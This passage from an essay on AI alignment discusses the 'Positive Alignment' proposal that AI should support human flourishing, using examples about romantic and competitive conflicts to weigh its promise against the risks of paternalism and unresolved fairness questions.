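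An AI could instead aim at people's flourishing. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. They want AI to support health, meaning, character and close relationships as well. They argue that preferences are a poor guide to these, since people may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to understanding.

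Aiming at flourishing would remove much of the conflict. Carla and Dana can't both win, but both can have good lives, and a hard defeat may even be part of a good life. Ana could flourish without Ben, so an AI with this aim would have less reason to give her what she wants at his expense and more reason to help her build a life she enjoys.

The danger is paternalism. Ana may know she would be happier if she gave up on Ben, and still not want to. Laukkonen and colleagues would let people decide for themselves what flourishing means and whether they want an AI to hold them to their long-term goals. If Ana chooses to go on hoping, the AI should presumably accept it. But the more the AI lets people define flourishing for themselves, the more their goals conflict again, because Carla may say that a good life for her includes that title.

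People's flourishing can also conflict when nobody defines it oddly. Suppose a tennis academy has one place left, and two girls would both thrive there and be miserable anywhere else. Laukkonen and colleagues ask for fairness between social groups and say that where values are fundamentally opposed, designing an AI becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice". But the AI would still need some way to decide which girl gets the place even if their values aren't opposed and they want it for the same good reasons.
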